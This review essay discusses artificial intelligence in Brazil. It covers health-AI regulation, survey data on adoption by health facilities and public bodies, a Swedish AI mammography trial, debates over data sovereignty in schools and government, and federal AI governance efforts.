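Two other chapters deal with regulation. One presents guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union. In *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023), WHO recommends requiring stronger evidence for riskier tools, and treats randomised trials as the best test for the most dangerous ones. That is a higher standard than most interviewees asked for. It also answers the complaint that regulation only slows things down, because a required trial produces the evidence needed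 to justify using the tool.

The other, by Daniel Dourado and Fernando Aith of the University of São Paulo, concerns transparency and whether people can get an explanation of a model's results. In a 2022 article, they had argued that Brazil's regulation of health AI begins with the LGPD, so the interviewees' complaint about missing rules needs some qualification. The law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, but this may apply to few medical decisions. If a doctor always makes the final decision, as the interviewees wanted, the decision is arguably not automated, even when the doctor agrees with the program every time.

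### What the survey measured

Cetic.br's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Advances in Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports that 18% of health facilities had adopted AI by 2025, based on interviews with 3,270 managers. The share was 31% among facilities with more than 50 beds and 29% among diagnostic and therapeutic services, such as laboratories and imaging clinics.

Adoption has probably risen since 2024, but the survey figures don't show by how much, because Cetic.br changed which facilities it asked about AI. Through 2024, it asked only those with an IT department, and the adoption figure that year was 4%. The 2025 figure is more than four times as high, but that year Cetic.br asked every facility with a computer, so a small clinic whose receptionist uses a chatbot could be counted for the first time.

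Most of the use also differs from what the interviewees hoped for. Among facilities with AI, 76% used generative models, 52% text mining and 48% process automation. The most common purpose was organising clinical and administrative processes. Only 32% of these facilities, or about 6% of all facilities, used AI to make treatment more efficient. This fits the interviewees' view that management tools spread faster than clinical ones, and gives little support to the idea that AI is already bringing specialist advice to remote towns.

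The 2025 figures come from managers, so they don't show whether physicians' use of generative AI has risen from the 17% in the 2024 survey.

Managers' reasons for not using AI differ from the obstacles raised in the interviews, where poor data and missing regulation came first. NIC.br's *TIC Saúde* (2026), the book of the survey, breaks these reasons down by type of facility. In hospitals with more than 50 beds, 63% of managers cited high costs, 56% said that AI was not a priority and 51% mentioned limits in data and training. In diagnostic services, 64% cited lack of priority and 60% lack of interest. This lack of interest, which better data and clearer rules will not overcome, is surprising because the interviewees saw the most progress in image-based diagnosis.

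On data exchange, the survey supports the interviewees' diagnosis:

| Facilities in 2025 | All | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can send or receive electronic referrals | 44% | 64% | 28% |
| Can send or receive reports on a patient's care | 41% | 55% | 29% |
| Can send or receive laboratory results | 37% | 47% | 29% |
| Have a formal information security policy | 42% | 28% | 54% |

Some 92% of facilities keep patient information electronically, so the main problem is now sharing records rather than digitizing them. Public facilities are well ahead of private ones in exchanging data, although the interviewees generally described the private sector as the leader in AI. Among public facilities, 64% have connected to the National Health Data Network, the federal platform for sharing records. This is the best evidence that the SUS could realize its advantage.

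In the last row, the facilities that share the most data are the least likely to have a security policy. Only about 30% of all facilities had taken steps such as appointing a data protection officer or preparing a plan for incidents, so the interviewees seem somewhat too confident in the LGPD, even if its rules on patient data are good.

### Do patients do better?

Neither the interviews nor the survey can show whether AI improves patients' outcomes. Doctors who use AI can't see how their patients would have fared without it. If those patients do well, the reason may be the AI, a better-equipped hospital or milder illness. Interviewing more doctors wouldn't solve this problem, and the 28 interviews weren't meant to measure outcomes.

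A randomised trial can separate these explanations because it assigns the AI at random. One public official in the 2024 study called AI demonstrably superior to the human eye at reading medical images. The best test of a similar claim is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

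Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings, which are often more dangerous, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The trial did not show whether fewer women died.

This is strong evidence for AI in diagnosis, and much better than anything available when Castello and colleagues did their interviews. But it supports using AI alongside radiologists, not in place of them. It also comes from a country with organised screening and enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice. AI can't save a second reading in a Brazilian town with one doctor and no radiologist, and it would take a trial in Brazil to find out whether AI would help the women there.

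## Control of data and technology in schools, workplaces and government

The Overview's contributors disagree about where schools, companies and ministries should get AI. Some would accept products from large foreign technology companies on better terms. Others want universities and companies to fund research together, or public bodies to build their own systems or use open software, whose code anyone can inspect and change. The choice affects who holds the data and how hard it is to switch if a supplier raises its prices or closes the service.

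### Schools and free platforms

Priscila Gonsales directs Instituto Educadigital, which promotes open education, and Tel Amiel teaches at the University of Brasília. In October 2020, they reported that 74% of Brazil's public universities and state education departments kept their e-mail on Google or Microsoft servers. The figure comes from Educação Vigiada (roughly, "education under surveillance"), a project that used a script to look up each institution's mail server. Their organisations helped run the project, but this matters little because anyone can repeat the lookup. The figure shows only who hosts the mail, so it doesn't distinguish a university with a strict contract from one that accepted a free account without reading the terms.

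Their argument about choice is stronger. If a school puts all its announcements on one app, parents who refuse the app miss the announcements. A pupil can't easily stay out of a class group that the teacher set up. Consent means little in these conditions, and advising families to use technology "consciously" makes them responsible for a decision that a head teacher or education secretary made. A university that adopts a free service may also shut down its own system, which makes the service much harder to leave later.

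Gonsales and Amiel recommend open technology, along with teaching materials that anyone may copy and adapt. Outsiders can check what data an open program collects, and a school can change its supplier without changing the program. The two concede that open programs are not always free of charge and that school managers often don't know who supplies such programs.

But open code doesn't stop whoever runs the server from losing the data. Cetic.br's figures in the April 2026 issue show that even among city governments with an IT department, only 32% of those outside the state capitals had an information security plan in 2023. City governments run many of Brazil's public schools. A small town with an open platform and no security plan could easily protect its pupils worse than Google does, so an open platform suits a federal university or a shared state service better than a town acting alone.

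The other contributors to the October 2020 issue write about children more generally. Sandra Cortesi and Alexa Hasse, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, agree that consent fails when refusing it means losing the service. They are more hopeful about AI tutors, however. They also point out that a system may need data from young people in under-represented groups to work well for them, which makes it harder to collect less data.

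Jasmina Byrne and Steven Vosloo of UNICEF want designers to build in privacy from the start and to consult children throughout. They also describe the algorithm that predicted British pupils' grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams. This public system marked down strong pupils at historically disadvantaged schools, which shows that public control does not guarantee fairness. The authorities soon went back to teachers' assessments.

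Luísa Adib Dino and Javiera Macaya of Cetic.br report on workshops with 42 adolescents in São Paulo and Manaus. The participants wanted to know who makes AI, where their data goes and who is responsible for it. They mostly associated AI with scientists and programmers, and rarely mentioned companies or the state, which Gonsales and Amiel most want to hold responsible. A 14-year-old boy in Manaus complained that technology recognises diversity only within Portuguese and ignores Indigenous peoples' languages.

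### Research with company money

The April 2024 issue presents a compromise between buying foreign products and building everything publicly. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence centers in Brazil* (Brandão, 2024) describes the research centres that Fapesp, the São Paulo state research agency, has set up through competitive calls. Companies co-finance the centres, help choose their research topics, take part in the work and use the results. By 2024 Fapesp had created 11 such centres for AI, one with IBM and ten with two federal ministries and CGI.br. Brandão works for Cetic.br, so his own institution is a partner in the programme he describes.

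Brandão puts public and private investment at about R$240 million over ten years, or R$24 million a year, excluding the universities' contributions. In the same issue, the Brazilian Academy of Sciences calls for an AI agency or programme with about R$1 billion a year for five years, roughly 40 times that annual amount.

Brandão also counts scientific papers on AI. Brazil published 2,202 in 2014–2018 and 3,367 in 2019–2023, but fell from 13th to 17th in the world because other countries' output grew faster. Brandão searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so the count would have missed papers that use only a narrower term such as "machine learning". Brazil ranked 30th at one of the main AI conferences, with 17 papers in five years.

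Companies may steer research towards their own needs. Most of the ten newer centres work on industry or health, and Brandão lists the only one with "education" in its name under training for industry. The IBM centre is a counterexample. According to Fabio Cozman of the University of São Paulo, its best-funded project builds tools for processing Portuguese. Another develops techniques for preserving Indigenous languages, which seems unlikely to be very profitable.

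Cozman also makes the issue's boldest case for national control, arguing that whoever controls how a society produces its texts controls its culture, so Brazil should build its own language models and buy the large computers they need. Cozman adds that other countries won't do this work for Brazil. That is a serious risk for Indigenous languages, which have few speakers and little written text, but much less likely for Portuguese, where the power of foreign companies is the better argument. Cozman's remark that language models cannot solve moderately complex logical problems is out of date, and their progress since 2024 has given Brazil more to catch up with.

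The Academy likewise fears that Brazil will only use AI that others design. Most AI patents filed in Brazil are based on American technology, and in 2016 the country produced fewer than 400 doctorates in computing. The Academy wants rules on foreign access to national databases, including health and education records, but it also suggests partnerships with platforms such as Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy. These positions are compatible if Brazil buys only technology it can easily replace and builds the rest, but the Academy doesn't explain how to decide which technology is easy to replace. It also doesn't address Gonsales and Amiel's concern about who would keep the pupils' records.

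The issue's other interview is with Luiz Alexandre Reali Costa, the manager of OBIA. The observatory began as one of 15 governance actions in the 2021 national AI strategy, and the only one the government made a priority. It was probably also among the easiest to carry out, because statistics don't oblige anyone to act. Costa says OBIA gathers indicators from ministries, research centres and Cetic.br to inform public policy. He admits that government, industry and academics want different things from it, and that keeping its methods up to date with the technology is hard. NIC.br's *Relatório de atividades 2025* lists OBIA among the organisation's regular activities, so it has moved past the start-up phase. OBIA can show where Brazil depends on a few suppliers, but it relies on others to act on that information.

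### Jobs and company data

The Academy also expects AI to threaten jobs that used to pay well, such as computer programming, while highly educated people take most of the gains. Recent Cetic.br figures cited by Santos and colleagues support the forecast of unequal gains, at least as far as access goes. In 2025, 69% of Internet users in Brazil's top social class had used generative AI, against 16% in the bottom two. The evidence on jobs is much weaker, because only 13% of companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2024 and none of these figures measures employment or pay.

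In the April 2026 issue, the lawyers Daniel Insulza and Zachary Nichols and the economist Georgina Núñez argue that companies adopting AI are neglecting data governance, the rules and duties that determine who may use which data and how. Managers reward fast launches, while careful record-keeping goes unnoticed. Legal, security and product teams work separately, and suppliers promise that their software will solve the problem. Employees also paste confidential documents into public chatbots.

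Insulza, Nichols and Núñez recommend that a firm catalogue every dataset it uses to train or run a model and check where each one came from. They also recommend contracts that forbid AI suppliers from using the firm's data to improve their general models without explicit approval. This advice is sensible and could also apply to schools. The evidence for the scale of the problem is weaker, because it comes largely from consultancies and software vendors. For example, Precisely, which sells data-quality software, co-produced a survey in which only 12% of companies considered their data good and accessible enough for AI.

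### The federal government's own systems

The federal government has moved furthest towards building its own AI. Its 2024–2028 plan, the Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), aims for technological sovereignty, social inclusion and better public services. The federal AI unit, the Núcleo de Inteligência Artificial (NIA), carries out part of the plan with the state IT companies Serpro and Dataprev, a school for civil servants and several research partners.

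In the government's 2025 questionnaire, 127 of 234 federal bodies said they developed AI with their own staff, while 61 hired private developers. Santos and colleagues present this partly as a response to tight budgets and the difficulty of buying from outside, so it doesn't only reflect a preference for sovereignty. The 234 bodies also reported serious obstacles to developing AI: 187 lacked money, 170 had trouble hiring or keeping skilled staff, and 165 had inadequate digital infrastructure. The PBIA's target is to train 115,000 federal employees by the end of 2026, and 28,000 had taken a course by the start of that year.

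The NIA has responded by building shared tools, so that each ministry doesn't have to build its own. It has helped to fund 25 projects by Brazilian start-ups, worth about R$80 million, and in December 2025 it began a four-year research programme worth R$390 million. Its most visible product is Chat Gov.br, which it launched with Dataprev in January 2026 to answer questions about university admission and student finance. The system searches a collection of official documents and passes the relevant text to a language model, which writes the answer. This makes invented answers less likely, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, contrary to what the officials say. The design also lets the government switch between models from different suppliers.

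At launch, Chat Gov.br worked only on WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta. The government had good reason to choose an app Brazilians already use, but a student who refused WhatsApp couldn't use the service. Queiroz (2026), in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*, reports that the national cloud that Serpro is preparing may also continue to use foreign technology. Sovereignty could mean Brazilian staff, servers on Brazilian soil, Brazilian-made models or simply the ability to change supplier. In their article, the officials don't choose between these goals, which have very different costs.

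Brazil had no public register of data centres, and until recently even their number was unknown. In *Mapeamento da infraestrutura digital no Brasil*, the lead article of the November 2025 issue, Brandão and Lins first tried to count them using the official business classification, but the most relevant category contained 62,580 establishments and only one of the three large data centres they used as a check. They then combined a database of network connections, a commercial directory and the lists of two certification bodies, removed the duplicates and found 465 sites that were probably private.

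Public bodies have little reason to appear in such lists, so Brandão and Lins used the records of IX.br, NIC.br's system for exchanging Internet traffic. They counted 89 public bodies that ran their own networks as likely owners of a data centre. This is an informed guess, as they acknowledge, and the method misses private server rooms that no company has registered, but it is a better starting point for policy than having no count.

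### Opening data and keeping it safe

More public control over data also raises the question of who else may use it. Verhulst thinks that generative AI could make public data useful to people who can't write code, but that data owners are restricting access, partly because they fear that AI companies will take their data. He calls these restrictions a "data winter".

Verhulst proposes that governments grant access to data under conditions that depend on the purpose and the risk, rather than publish everything, because openness alone can be insufficient or even harmful. Each institution would have data stewards, staff who decide who may reuse which data, and the communities the data describe would have a say. A steward might let a university train a model on health records inside a secure system but refuse a request to copy them. This is more practical than a general call for openness or closure,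 but it needs trained people in thousands of institutions, and the interview includes no example of a country that has managed this.

Brazil's government has more basic work to do first. In October 2026, the federal audit court found that none of 239 federal organisations had fully adopted a basic set of 56 security measures (Queiroz, 2026, *TCU mantém alerta de alto risco cibernético*). Missing one measure was enough to fail, so the result doesn't show how weak the typical organisation is. But it does mean that moving data from a foreign company to a ministry won't automatically make it safer. In November, the minister for public management, Esther Dweck, admitted that the government did not know about some of its own databases. The catalogue that Insulza and colleagues recommend to companies would be a good start for the government too.

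### Use has grown faster than the rules

Newspapers reported in July 2026 that 59% of federal and state bodies used AI, a figure from the 2025 edition of Cetic.br's government survey. The table below compares the results in Cetic.br's *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais, por uso de tecnologias de inteligência artificial* with those for 2023.

| Bodies that used AI in the previous 12 months | 2023 | 2025 |
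|---|---|---|
| All federal and state bodies | 30% | 59% |
| Federal | 49% | 70% |
| State | 28% | 58% |
| Judiciary | 68% | 94% |

Some press reports are unreliable on the details. *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, 2026) gives 94% for the judiciary in the headline and 99% in the text. It gives 34% for the executive, but Cetic.br's table has 55%. The survey also covered AI in city governments for the first time. According to NovoEste's *IA está presente em 6 de cada 10 órgãos públicos* (2026), 27% of them used it, from 22% in towns of up to 10,000 people to 85% in cities of more than 500,000.

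In the government's questionnaire, only 58 of 234 federal executive bodies (25%) had an AI system in operation in late 2025. The two sources cover different bodies and use different questions, but the gap suggests that the survey's 70% for "used AI" includes a lot of light or experimental use. The number of working systems is still rising quickly, from 117 in 2024 to 182 in 2025 and, according to Queiroz's account of Dweck's speech, more than 300 in November 2026.

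The survey does not fully support either side of the section's central dispute. Cetic.br's *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais que possuem parcerias* shows that public bodies using AI most often had other public bodies as development partners (54%), followed by universities or research centres (29%) and private organisations (28%). But these figures cover partnerships to develop AI, so they are little help in estimating how many bodies simply subscribe to a foreign product.

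Federal bodies have adopted AI ethics policies and committees faster than they have changed how they build AI systems. Between 2024 and 2025, the number with guidelines or policies on AI ethics rose from 8 to 41, and the number with ethics committees from 6 to 23. The number that considered ethics throughout a system's life rose only from 18 to 22, and the number with specific measures to make AI behave ethically from 6 to 11. The bodies reported these figures themselves, so the true numbers may be lower.

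The NIA has written a self-assessment for project teams. A team answers 12 questions that place its system at low, medium, high or excessive risk, then up to 44 more, depending on the level. The team receives a score from one to five and a list of recommendations. If the risk is excessive, it is advised to reconsider the project. The assessment is useful if a team answers carefully, but because teams rate their own systems, a careless team can give itself a good score. The courts' rules are stricter. A court must withdraw a tool if it can't remove the tool's bias.

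A general law could impose such duties more widely. Bill 2338/2023 follows the European approach, with stricter obligations for riskier uses. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but Congress was still considering it in April 2026. Cozman prefers rules for particular sectors to a broad law that might hold back innovation. Costa and the Academy share some of that concern, while Magrani wanted law based on human rights. AI has spread through public bodies without a general law, which gives less reason to fear that regulation is holding Brazil back, at least in government.

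The executive branch can regulate its own use of AI without waiting for Congress. In November 2026, Dweck announced that it would adopt a general policy on AI governance, which it had not yet completed. It was already preparing systems that can change official records during a conversation with a citizen. A mistake in one of these systems could cause someone to lose a benefit, which is much worse than getting a wrong answer about an exam date.
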